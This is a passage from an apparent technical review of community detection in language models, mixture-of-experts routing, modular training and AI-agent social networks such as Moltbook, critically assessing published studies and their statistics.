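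A module here is a set of neurons that are unusually active on one kind of request. Yu and colleagues report no ablations, so the neurons in the programming module may not be necessary for programming. In the Llama-3.1-8B comparison, communities based on activation alone explained no more predictions than shuffled ones did, which is a reason to be cautious about modules defined this way.

### Weight matrices and human skills

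*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* starts instead from a list of 53 human skills in four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The researchers collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, took up to 100 questions from each set, and asked ChatGPT 3.5 which skills each question requires.

They studied three related models with about seven billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna. The parts they grouped were whole weight matrices, of which each layer has seven (four in the attention component and three in the block of neurons). For each set of questions, they pruned the weights that seemed least important and gave every matrix the value

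importance = ( 1 − | change in accuracy | ) × share of the matrix's weights that remain

The researchers multiplied these values by the number of questions that need a skill, then summed over all 174 sets to get a tie between each skill and each matrix. They projected these ties into one graph of skills and one of matrices, and partitioned both with Louvain. For the matrices, they combined 100 runs into one partition.

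The communities of skills did not match the four human categories. The adjusted Rand index compares partitions by counting pairs of nodes and is 0 for chance agreement. It stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models and every amount of pruning. Adjusted mutual information was between about −0.05 and 0.10.

This mismatch is only weak evidence about how the models work. ChatGPT's labels may be wrong, and the graph links skills to matrices only through whole sets of questions. If most sets require both reasoning and working memory, those two skills will have similar links to the matrices even if the model handles them separately. Communities can also reflect something real that the labels don't describe, as Peel and colleagues showed for other networks.

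The researchers also report that each community of matrices has a distinct mixture of skills, with p-values below 0.05. But they had linked matrices that matter for the same skills, so the communities were almost guaranteed to have different mixtures.

The communities are not well separated either. The researchers measured this with the participation coefficient

P = 1 − Σ_s ( k_s / k )²

where k is a matrix's total edge weight and k_s is the part that goes to community s. It is 0 if all the edge weight goes to one community. Most matrices had values between 0.6 and 1. At 0.6, no single community can have more than 63% of a matrix's edge weight, and at 0.8 the limit is 45%. The paper describes the communities as tightly knit and loosely connected to each other, but these values suggest that most matrices have a large share of their ties outside their own community.

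The most informative part of the study is an experiment with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular task. If a community of matrices specializes in certain skills, training only that community should be an efficient way to improve performance on questions that need them. The researchers matched communities to sets of questions with a similar mixture of skills and trained the models in different ways:

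| Matrices trained | Result |
|---|---|
| All | Highest accuracy |
| The matching community | No significant advantage over random matrices, but the largest changes in the weights |
| Random matrices, equal in number | No significant difference from the matching community |

They conclude that targeting a community gives no clear advantage, and advise against choosing matrices rigidly by their skills. They suggest that future methods should account for connections across the whole network.

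The control was demanding because each random matrix was of the same type as the one it replaced and came from only one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, the random set may have contained much of the same function. The validation set also had only 100 samples, so a difference of a few percentage points would be hard to detect. The experiment shows that these communities were of little practical use for training, but it doesn't rule out specialization.

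### Comparisons with brains

Researchers often compare such groups with brain regions, but the similarities are loose. Li and colleagues compare their lobes with areas such as Broca's area, which is involved in producing speech. Compact regions reduce the amount of nerve fibre a brain needs, but no fibres connect the directions in a layer's activations. Even if features with related uses do lie close together, the reason must be different.

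The skill study compares language models with three kinds of nervous system. In an octopus, parts of the nervous system work largely independently. The human brain has specialized regions with limited links between them. In birds and small mammals, specialized regions depend on extensive exchange with each other. The researchers think language models most resemble this last group, mainly because training a selected community gave no advantage.

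That result would also be expected if the communities had no separate functions. The comparison with birds depends on specialized parts existing and cooperating closely, which the experiment did not establish. Ablation could test whether they do, but the studies that rely most on it examine groups much smaller than a lobe.

### Supernodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the neurons or features that contributed most, and its edges show how much they influenced each other. Even a short prompt can produce hundreds or thousands of nodes, so researchers group those that play similar roles into supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph.

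Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping with spectral clustering. They give each neuron two lists of numbers for every prompt. One list shows how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The other shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the model's most likely next tokens. If a is the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists and b that of their output lists, their similarity on the prompt is

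s = 2ab / (a + b)

with negative values of a or b replaced by 0. The edge weight is the average of s over all the prompts where both neurons appear.

This formula, the harmonic mean, is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 get 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. The formula deals with a problem Lange and colleagues found in image networks, where grouping neurons by what they respond to gave different results from grouping them by their effects. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" will not count as similar if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it.

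Arora and colleagues tested the method on state-capital questions like the one about Dallas in their earlier work. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs with k-means. However, the clusters were not sharply separated. Their average silhouette score was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where high scores mean that groups are compact and far apart.

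The following table shows the effect of setting two kinds of cluster to zero in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. For Dallas, the model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| City in the question | Without the cluster for starting a capital's name | Without the cluster for the place |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas 93.4% | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| Los Angeles | California 87.1% | Sacramento 89.1% |
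| Savannah | Georgia 96.5% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |

Removing the first cluster made the model name the state instead of its capital in the first two examples, and made it even more likely to do so in the third, where it already preferred "Georgia". Removing the clusters for places had less consistent effects. Removing the one for Dallas greatly reduced the probability of the right answer, but removing the one for Los Angeles barely changed the probability of "Sacramento", which was about 93% to 95% after most other ablations.

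Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that led the model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of 50 responses. Removing a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88%, and doubling their activations lowered it to 20%, as the label suggests. Removing a cluster of 23 neurons labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate to 0%. This was the opposite of what both the label and a correlation suggested, since the model gave less harmful advice on variants of the prompt where this cluster was more influential.

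The main results compare these changes with the unaltered model, not with the effect of changing random groups of neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports a better-controlled test, which groups features instead of neurons and uses fixed rules instead of clustering. For each prompt, a language model writes a few related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Features that consistently respond most strongly to the same word get that word as their name. Features that respond just before a word appears get names like "say Austin". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

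Birardi and Paulo then try to swap one state for another inside Gemma-2-2B. They suppress the supernodes for the original state, amplify those for the target state, and check whether the model outputs the target state's capital. As controls, they use random features, matched in number at each layer, and features chosen only for their high influence in the graph.

| Features changed | Successful swaps among 2,450 pairs of states |
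|---|---|
| Supernodes | 72.8% |
| High-influence features | 4.2% |
| Random features | 0.7% |

For each pair, they count the best result among several combinations of supernodes and amplification strengths. This makes success easier, but it cannot explain most of the gap, because they also searched for the best strength in the controls and took the best of three random sets. A more serious limitation is that some combinations include the features for the capital itself, and getting "Austin" by amplifying features for Austin shows little about whether the model first works out the state. On other subjects, the supernodes succeeded in 77.8% of swaps between fictional characters' authors and 41.7% between company founders, but in only 18.9% between painters' first names.

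In a smaller comparison, Birardi and Paulo tested their automatic supernodes against supernodes grouped by a person, which existed only for Dallas. With Dallas as the target, the automatic supernodes redirected the answer for 40 of the other 49 states, the manual ones for 38, and random features for none.

Simple cases may not need clustering. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to group the features into supernodes, without showing it the graph's edges. On 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas before naming its capital, the model produced a supernode for that step in 97. Suppressing these supernodes generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. But on arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to capture what researchers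 already knew about the computation. Patel and colleagues list the missing edges as a limitation. Partitioning the graph may therefore be most useful where features are hard to describe in words.

### Do the reports agree?

The studies group different things, so their results cannot directly confirm each other. The table below orders the studies by the strength of their experimental evidence that the groups have particular effects on the model's output.

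| Study | What it groups | Basis for grouping | Evidence from changing the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | Features in the graph for one prompt | Fixed rules | Large effects, far above random features |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons that matter for one task | Similar inputs and effects | Large effects for some clusters, compared with the unaltered model |
| Patel and colleagues | Features in the graph for one prompt | A language model's judgment | Expected effects for the intermediate step |
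| *Unraveling the cognitive patterns* | Weight matrices | Importance for the same skills | No advantage over random matrices in fine-tuning |
| Li and colleagues | Features in one layer | Presence in the same texts | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Neurons in all layers | High activation on the same requests | None |

The last two are hard to rank against each other. Li and colleagues rank slightly higher because they compared their lobes with shuffled and random data, but that comparison covers the features' directions, not their effects. The skill study ranks above both because it includes an experiment that could have supported its communities, even though the result did not.

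The reports agree most about code and mathematics. Li and colleagues found a lobe for both, and Yu and colleagues found separate programming and mathematics modules whose neurons lie close together on a map of similar activity. Both results come from activations, and text with code or equations looks very different from ordinary prose. The results are therefore good evidence that such text activates a different set of parts, but not that those parts form a unit with its own function.

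The skill study's communities did not correspond to human skills, which seems to conflict with this result, but both can be correct. A single weight matrix contains millions of weights and serves thousands of neurons. If every layer has some neurons for programming and some for translation, no matrix will specialize in either, even though separate groups of neurons do. Yu and colleagues' modules contain neurons from many layers, which fits this explanation.

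Ablating the lobe for code and mathematics would help to settle whether it is a functional module. But removing thousands of features that are active on code would probably harm the model's predictions about code whether or not the features work together. A better test would compare this harm with the harm from removing a set of features from other lobes with the same total activity on code. If the lobe is a functional module, removing it should do more harm.

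## What does community detection add when a network is built from modules?

Some networks have intended module boundaries because their designers built them from separate parts or trained them to divide into parts. Researchers can test whether these parts do separate jobs and compare them with the communities they detect. They can't make that comparison in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows in advance where the boundaries between its modules lie.

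### Experts as nodes

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain several blocks of neurons, called experts, in place of one large block. A small component, the router, scores every expert for the current token and sends the token only to the k experts with the highest scores. *Occult* (2025), which aims to speed up the training and running of such models, gives the layer's output as

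MoE(x) = Σ_i R_i(x) × E_i(x)

where x is the list of activations for the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and R_i(x) is its score, set to 0 for experts outside the top k. The model saves computation by skipping those experts.

All the experts in a layer read the same activations and add to the same output. They are separate because the router switches each one on or off as a whole. A partitioning method should therefore recover the experts fairly easily from a graph of correlations between neurons, which would be a useful check on the method. Recovering them would not show that any expert has a distinct function, since the router learns during training which tokens to send where.

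Researchers usually make each expert a node, and *Occult* weights the edge between two experts by the number of tokens that go to both. The table below gives invented counts for five experts and 1,000 tokens, where each token goes to two experts.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 180 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| B | 180 | – | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| C | 10 | 10 | – | 180 | 150 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 180 | – | 150 |
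| E | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | – |
| Tokens received | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 600 |

A and B clearly belong together, as do C and D, while E works equally often with everyone. Maximizing modularity still puts E in one of the two pairs, because that gives a modularity of 0.115, compared with 0.025 for leaving E alone. The score is the same for either pair, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

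*Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) uses normalized pointwise mutual information as the edge weight, which corrects for how often each expert is used:

NPMI = ln[ p_ij / (p_i × p_j) ] / ( −ln p_ij )

Here p_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and p_ij is the share that experts i and j both receive. The value is 1 if two experts always appear together, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they appear together less often than they would by chance. It is 0.22 for A and B, −0.18 for A and E, and −0.54 for A and C. If the researcher drops negative edges, only the two pairs remain and E has no edges. But E's negative values come partly from the routing rule. Each token goes to only two experts, so choosing one leaves less room for the others, and most pairs appear together less often than they would if the router chose each expert independently.

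### What joint routing shows

*Shape Mutating Expert Compression* applies this measure to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, using 13 datasets. It reports communities of experts that persist across the datasets and become more numerous in deeper layers. Their persistence makes them less likely to be an artifact of one dataset. The strongest edges differ between code, mathematics and web text, which suggests some specialization by subject.

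The communities appear even though the experts' weights are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have almost no similarity when compared entry by entry. Two experts could do the same computation and still show little similarity in this comparison if their neurons were in a different order.

Three other studies analyze joint routing by counting pairs of experts, without dividing the experts into communities. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) calculates the share of expert i's tokens that also go to expert j. In the invented example, this share is 0.43 from A to E but 0.25 from E to A, because E receives more tokens. Most pairs in the study's models have low values, which the paper interprets as a sign of growing diversity among the experts. However, each expert's values must add up to k − 1, because every token it receives also goes to k − 1 other experts. With 8 of 64 experts per token, the average is therefore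 7/63, or 0.11, whatever the experts have learned. The highest value is more informative. It rises from 0.38 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 18, so some experts in later layers share most of their tokens with one other expert.

*BuddyMoE* (2025) uses counts of how often experts are selected together to find experts that can replace each other when memory is short. It treats frequent joint selection as evidence that two experts have similar functions, but experts with complementary functions would also be selected together often. Replacing one expert with the other and measuring the effect on the output would distinguish these cases.

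*Chain-of-Experts* (2025) passes each token through the same layer's experts several times and counts how often tokens move from one expert to another. Tokens follow fewer routes on mathematical questions than on general text. This could indicate a group of experts for mathematics, but mathematical questions also contain fewer kinds of tokens, which would concentrate the routes even without such a group.

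Community detection can be useful here if a job needs several experts. To test this, a researcher could disable all the experts in one community and compare the damage with that from disabling equally busy experts from different communities. The router would then send the affected tokens to the next-ranked experts, which might partly hide the damage.

### When designed modules specialize

Béna and Goodman's two-part networks specialized only when almost no connections remained between the halves, even though the task should have favoured specialization. Each half receives one digit, and the network has to output one half's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other half's digit otherwise. Each half therefore needs only one bit of information from the other, which is whether its digit is odd or even.

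If a fraction p of the possible connections between two equal halves exist, modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / [ 2(1 + p) ]

In the 2021 experiments, each half of the network had 100 neurons, so there were 10,000 possible connections in each direction. At a modularity of 0.35, about 1,760 of these remain, and the halves could still show almost no specialization. At 0.49, about 100 remain. Even 100 connections can carry far more than one bit, and nothing in the training stops the halves from sharing more information than they need.

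To measure specialization, Béna and Goodman compared how strongly each half was linked to its own digit and to the other one:

specialization = (own − other) / (own + other)

One measure comes from freezing the network and training a small readout to name each digit from the activity of one half. If the readout is 90% accurate on that half's own digit and 30% accurate on the other, the half scores 0.5. This measure and one based on correlations started to rise only when modularity exceeded 0.49. A third, based on which weights a mask selects for each digit, rose substantially from a modularity of about 0.4.

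The 2025 experiments varied the task and the networks' resources. The halves specialized less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then revealed much about the other. They specialized more when they had to recognize letters from two separate sets. When the halves received separate inputs, specialization depended most on the number of connections between them. When both halves received both digits, it depended most on their size, and they specialized when neither had enough neurons to recognize both digits. Experts in a language model also share their input, so smaller experts might specialize more, but these toy networks had no router and are weak evidence for this.

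Some of the networks also divided the work in a way the measures didn't detect. When each half had its own output and the more confident output became the answer, one half often came to determine most of the answers while the other supplied context. The half that determined most of the answers needed information about both digits, so the measures rated it as unspecialized.

Specialization also changed while the network was running, which a partition of the wiring can't show. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate. If one digit appeared before the other, both halves at first specialized in the visible digit.

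### Making the graph easier to divide

Several researchers have added a term to the training loss that rewards separation. Filan and colleagues used the eigenvalues from spectral clustering, which are low when a graph divides easily:

loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × ( λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄ )

Training can lower these eigenvalues gradually because each has a derivative with respect to the weights. In the graph of six colleagues, λ₂ falls if the tie between Cleo and Dev weakens or the tie between Ana and Ben strengthens.

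They tested the penalty on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The table gives averages over ten networks of each kind.

| Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
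| Penalty and pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy. Their results only partly support this. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the networks' n-cut but lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies even more, so it seems to have changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. With pruning, the gap between the two n-cuts widened from 0.32 to 0.80, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

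They also tried setting up groups before training by giving each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then multiplying weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all other weights between hidden neurons by 0.6. In larger networks trained on full-size digits and then pruned, this gave an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for shuffled copies, with no loss of accuracy. But the starting weights already put 46% of the weight between hidden layers inside the random groups, compared with 10% without this scaling, so much of the low n-cut could be left over from the start rather than learned. The method was much less effective in convolutional networks.

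Filan and colleagues did not test whether the groups from either method had functions.

### A cost for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which doesn't specify any groups. It gives each neuron a position on a plane and charges for long connections, much as long nerve fibres are costly for a brain:

loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d_ij | w_ij |

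where d_ij is the distance between neurons i and j. (A smaller term covers the biases.) In one experiment, layers were 2 units wide and 0.5 apart, so a connection from one end of a layer to the opposite end of the next cost five times as much as one straight ahead. From time to time, the method also swaps the positions of two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the connections. A swap leaves the network's output unchanged but can remove long connections that gradual training leaves in place.

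The networks were small. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on tasks such as adding modulo 59. The relative loss in performance was larger for networks that had to calculate formulas, where the error rose by about 1.3 to 11 times but remained small.

The formulas also gave the clearest evidence of useful modules. One network had to calculate two unrelated quantities,

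y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

and it split into two parts, each connected only to the inputs it needed. Another had to calculate the distance between two points. One of its layers had a single active neuron, whose activation closely followed the squared distance, an intermediate step in the calculation. The researchers had not told either network where to divide, so these matches with the known structure of the task are good evidence that the method can reveal it.

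The network for addition modulo 59 developed three parallel modules. Removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but in a majority vote the two remaining modules could still produce the right answer if they agreed on it. The modules may instead supply different pieces of evidence that the network adds together, like the frequencies in the addition networks that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. Changing the initial weights by about a millionth changed many of the final connections, though the modules mostly stayed in the same places.

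Liu and colleagues identified modules by looking at drawings of the networks, in which the smallest weights are too thin to see. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, automated this step. They trained networks to move through small grids towards a goal, with a similar penalty for long connections. As they increased the penalty, the networks formed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, while the average success rate fell moderately.

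Ordinary Louvain did not reliably find these modules, even though they were obvious. It split some of them across layers and did poorly on inputs that connect to many neurons. Soligo and colleagues therefore left out the inputs at first and assigned them afterwards. They then merged communities whenever merging raised the sum of two scores. The first is isolation, the share of a module's edge weight that stays inside it. The second is the agreement between the partition of the weights and a partition of the neurons' correlations.

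Merging improved isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7% on average. Some improvement was guaranteed because the procedure chooses merges to improve these measures, so the match with the directions of movement is better evidence. The paper also reports checking the modules' functions by changing weights directly.

### Choosing the groups in advance

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, assign neurons to groups themselves and train the network to respect the boundaries. Their loss is

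loss = prediction loss − λC

where C is the sum of squared weights inside groups divided by the sum of all squared weights. They first tried starting from groups found by spectral clustering, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they simply divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons.

This worked well by their own measure, C. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two rounds of fine-tuning raised C for four groups from 0.24 to 0.97 (chance would give 0.25). They report no overall loss of performance in the models they tested, which included image networks, a small transformer for modular addition and GPT-2 small.

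Golechha and colleagues tested what each group does in an image network trained on CIFAR-10 by switching off one group, or all groups except one. One group was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. When they removed every connection that a given class didn't need, networks trained without the extra term kept on average 61% more parameters, so the modular networks used smaller circuits. Smaller circuits should be easier to study, though circuit size doesn't measure whether a person understands them better.

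The results for GPT-2 small are harder to interpret as specialization. Golechha and colleagues took predictions that the full model got right and kept only one of four groups at a time. No single group was sufficient for about 30% of these predictions in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular one. But for many predictions in the modular model, three of the four groups were each sufficient alone. If each group had a different function, usually only one would be sufficient. The result looks more like redundancy, or like the predictions hardly depend on these layers. Switching off all four groups would help distinguish these explanations.

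### Real modules or a better score

A high value of C is weak evidence by itself that the groups are independent. C uses squared weights, so small weights contribute very little to it. If all weights inside the four groups have one size and all weights between them have another, then at a C of 0.97 about a quarter of the total absolute weight still runs between groups. Training could also raise C without changing the output, by increasing a weight inside a group from a neuron that is never active.

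Experiments with designed modules suggest that groups may have to be almost completely separate before they specialize. With two groups, fine-tuning raised C in Pythia-70m to 0.983. If the groups have equal weight, this corresponds to a modularity of about 0.48 in a graph of squared weights. In Béna and Goodman's toy networks, two of the three measures of specialization had not started to rise at that modularity. The networks are too different for a direct comparison, though.

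Community detection on a network trained to respect chosen groups would mostly return those groups. This would confirm that the training had changed the graph but add no evidence about function. Detection is more useful on a network trained with a penalty on long connections, or on a graph of experts, because nobody has specified the groups in advance.

Ablation results also need a control, because Golechha and colleagues' extra term weakens most of the connections in a layer, which could make circuits smaller wherever the boundaries lie. A researcher could test this by training a second network that spares the same number of connections, chosen at random so that they form no groups. If its circuits shrink just as much, the reduction comes from having fewer strong connections. The training has produced real modules if only the grouped network develops parts that can be removed without harming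 other tasks.

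## What do communities among AI agents correspond to?

AI agents are already separate units, since each one runs by itself and leaves its own log. The open question is which agents belong together and why. A community could be a team with a shared job, but it could also be agents that read the same forum, descend from the same parent or carry the same label.

### From logs to an interaction graph

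Replies are the most direct kind of tie. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, study a discussion site for agents. They draw an edge from each commenting agent to the author of the comment or post it answers, and weight the edge by the number of replies. The same rule works for messages between agents on a project.

Most partitioning methods ignore the direction of replies, so researchers usually add the replies in both directions, which hides one-sided attention. If A comments on B's posts 40 times without an answer, and C and D write to each other 20 times each, both pairs get a weight of 40. Most ties on Moltbook are one-sided. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 1% of directed edges had an edge in the opposite direction, while *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues,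 2026) found 12.9%. Part of the gap is probably because Price and colleagues had only comments made directly on posts, so an author who answered a commenter in the same thread did not create a return edge.

Agents can also be linked without interacting. Price and colleagues built a second graph in which two agents have an edge if both posted in the same submolt, one of Moltbook's topic forums. Each submolt they share adds 1/(k − 1) to their edge's weight, where k is the number of agents who posted there. A shared submolt with 5 posters therefore adds 0.25, while one with 5,001 adds 0.0002. A graph linking coding agents that edit the same files would work in much the same way.

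Edges can also record agreement. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) count how often an agent's next vote matches the vote another agent has just sent it. A match may mean that the sender persuaded the recipient, or that the recipient would have voted that way anyway.

*TerraLingua* (2026) combines several kinds of tie in a simulated world where agents search for food, have offspring and leave written notes, known as artifacts. Every event between two agents adds a fixed amount to their edge:

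| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| One agent sees the other | 0.1 |
| Message | 0.5 |
| Gift of energy | 1 |
| Theft of energy | −1 |
| Exchange of an artifact | 5 |
| One agent is the other's parent | 10 |

These values are judgments about what matters socially, and they affect the result. Being someone's parent counts as much as 20 messages, so some communities may simply be families.

Before looking for communities, the researchers drop the minus signs so that both conflict and cooperation count as social ties. This can erase a division that is obvious in the logs. Suppose six agents form two rival trios. Each pair within a trio exchanges three gifts, and each pair from different trios commits three thefts. Without signs, all 15 pairs have a weight of 3, and no division of the graph has a modularity above 0. With the gifts alone, the two trios are separate and the modularity is 0.5. Adding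 up the events before dropping the signs creates another problem, because a pair with five gifts and five thefts gets the same weight as two agents that never interacted. Building separate graphs for friendly and hostile events avoids both problems.

A graph also depends on the period it covers. The TerraLingua graph covers a whole run, which can last 3,000 steps, but no agent lives longer than 100, so a community can include agents that were never alive at the same time. This is reasonable for studying traditions that outlive their founders, but it would mislead anyone asking which agents are working together now. Price and colleagues also made a separate graph for each day, which revealed a change that a single graph would have hidden. From 4 February, posts in a submolt about the digital currency USDC, many of them hackathon entries, drew about 3% of each day's comments, up from none.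 However, short windows contain fewer events, so communities found in them are more likely to be due to chance.

### Communities and roles

A community is a group of agents that interact with each other. It differs from a role, which agents can share without any contact if they do the same kind of work.

A software team might have a planner, three coders and a reviewer, with every message going to or from the planner. Its graph is a star with four edges and the planner at the center. Treating the whole team as one community gives a modularity of 0, and every division scores lower. Splitting off the reviewer, for example, gives −0.03. The team performs three functions, but its graph contains no clusters that match them.

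If we add a second team of the same kind, with one tie between the two planners, dividing the graph by team gives a modularity of 0.39. Dividing it by role, with the two planners in one group, the six coders in another and the two reviewers in a third, gives −0.32. A method that maximizes modularity will therefore return the teams rather than the roles. Either division could be functional, since removing one team would stop work on one product, while removing both reviewers would let more errors into both products.

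Even a stochastic block model, which can group agents that have no contact with each other, could not tell the reviewer from the coders here, because each is tied only to the planner. To separate them, a researcher would need to know what the messages contain or what the agents did between messages, such as editing code or running tests.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a site like Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote there, while people watch. Hou and Ji collected its public posts on 2 February and obtained a graph of 17,417 agents with 161,320 directed edges. They merged the two directions and searched for communities by greedy modularity maximization. For comparison, they rewired the graph at random while keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing edges. The real graph had substantially higher modularity than the rewired ones,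 and its communities were more equal in size.

The communities are therefore unlikely to be a by-product of some agents being much more active than others. But the rewiring also removes the effects of the site itself. It can have an agent that only visited a cryptocurrency forum on Friday comment on a philosophy post from Monday. Agents that see the same posts will comment on the same authors' posts even if they choose among them at random, and this alone would raise modularity above that of the rewired graphs. A stricter null model would swap comments only within the same submolt and the same hour. If the real graph still had higher modularity, that would suggest the agents prefer particular partners.

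Hou and Ji's results for small groups are harder to interpret. The graph was more clustered than its rewired versions, meaning two agents tied to a third agent were more often tied to each other. But in a random sample of 5,000 agents, nearly every pattern of ties among three agents, including closed triangles, was rarer than in the rewired graphs.

Other studies of Moltbook's first two weeks found very different numbers of communities:

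| Study | What an edge means | Method | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Both agents posted in the same submolt | Louvain, γ = 2 | 79 |
| Price and colleagues | One agent commented on the other's post | Louvain, γ = 2 | 56 |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Comment or reply | Label propagation | 18 |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Comment or reply | Greedy modularity maximization | 109 |

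Li, Ma and colleagues interpret their two results as a hierarchy, with 18 broad communities containing 109 finer ones. The counts alone don't show that each of the 109 lies inside one of the 18, as a hierarchy requires, and the two methods may just disagree.

Modularity in Price and colleagues' graphs depends heavily on how edges are defined. It was 0.65 when edges linked agents that had posted in the same submolt, and 0.30 when edges represented comments. The share of edges running between communities was 35% in the first graph and 70% in the second. Leaving out submolts with more than 100 posting agents raised the first graph's modularity to 0.90, with 99 communities among 804 agents. This high value partly reflects how the graph was built. Every agent that posted in a submolt is linked to all the others that did, and 88% of agents posted in only one, so the communities are largely a list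 of the small submolts.

One community did have an obvious common purpose. Its 14 accounts, with names such as XNO_Scout, all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano. They might belong to one person, or to several people who gave their agents similar instructions. Price and colleagues avoid claims about who or what was behind an account, because public posts are not enough to determine this.

Hubs describe much of the site better than clusters do. In Li, Ma and colleagues' graph of 22,021 agents, the median agent had 5 ties and the most connected one had 16,879. Price and colleagues gave each agent one score for commenting on popular authors and another for attracting active commenters. No agent was in the top 20 on both scores. These scores describe roles, which a partition into communities would not reveal, since two prolific commenters may reply to the same authors but never to each other.

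Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found a fragmented network in a much smaller sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. Its modularity was 0.352, which they consider a weak division. The graph had 366 strongly connected components, groups in which every member can reach every other by following the direction of the edges. The published density and average degree imply only about 380 agents, so nearly every agent was a component by itself, and a path from one agent to another almost never led back. The modularity score does not capture this because its calculation ignores direction.

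### Social form and human influence

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Moltbook's own forums, called submolts, work as communities. It uses 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. In 92.5% of the 5,400 submolts, every topic appeared in roughly equal proportions, and 97.9% of agents never posted in a submolt that matched their own profile. More than 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and their posts.

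Li, Ma and colleagues found more focused discussion in the submolts. In three finance submolts, between 66% and 71% of posts were about tokens and trading, and in the philosophy submolt, 73% were about consciousness and identity. Both findings can be true because Li, Ma and colleagues examined the largest submolts in the first week, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues counted thousands of small ones over a longer period. Even in the earlier data, focused discussion was a small part of the site, since 70% of posts were in the general submolt, which had no dominant topic.

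If many comments have little to do with the posts they answer, a reply edge may only mean that a post was near the top of an agent's feed. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute much of the agents' behaviour to Moltbook's instruction files. Agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, download a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and follow it. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts fell by half. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Many agents following the same checklist could produce hubs and clusters without preferring one another.

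People also influence the agents directly. Hou and Ji, who describe Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI, point out that people design the agents and write their prompts. Price and colleagues cite news reports of a security flaw that left it unclear whether agents or people were operating the accounts. The studies are good evidence of how activity on the site is structured, but weak evidence of how agents would organize themselves without human influence.

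### TerraLingua

TerraLingua gives researchers more control, because they can change the environment and know that every participant is an agent. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50 × 50 grid. An agent sees only its surroundings and can move, send messages, give or take energy, reproduce, and write or edit artifacts. The researchers tested eight versions of the world, running each five times.

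They searched for communities with speaker-listener label propagation, which allows communities to overlap. They then gave the logs of each community's members to another language model, which labelled events and patterns such as cooperation, conflict and division of labour.

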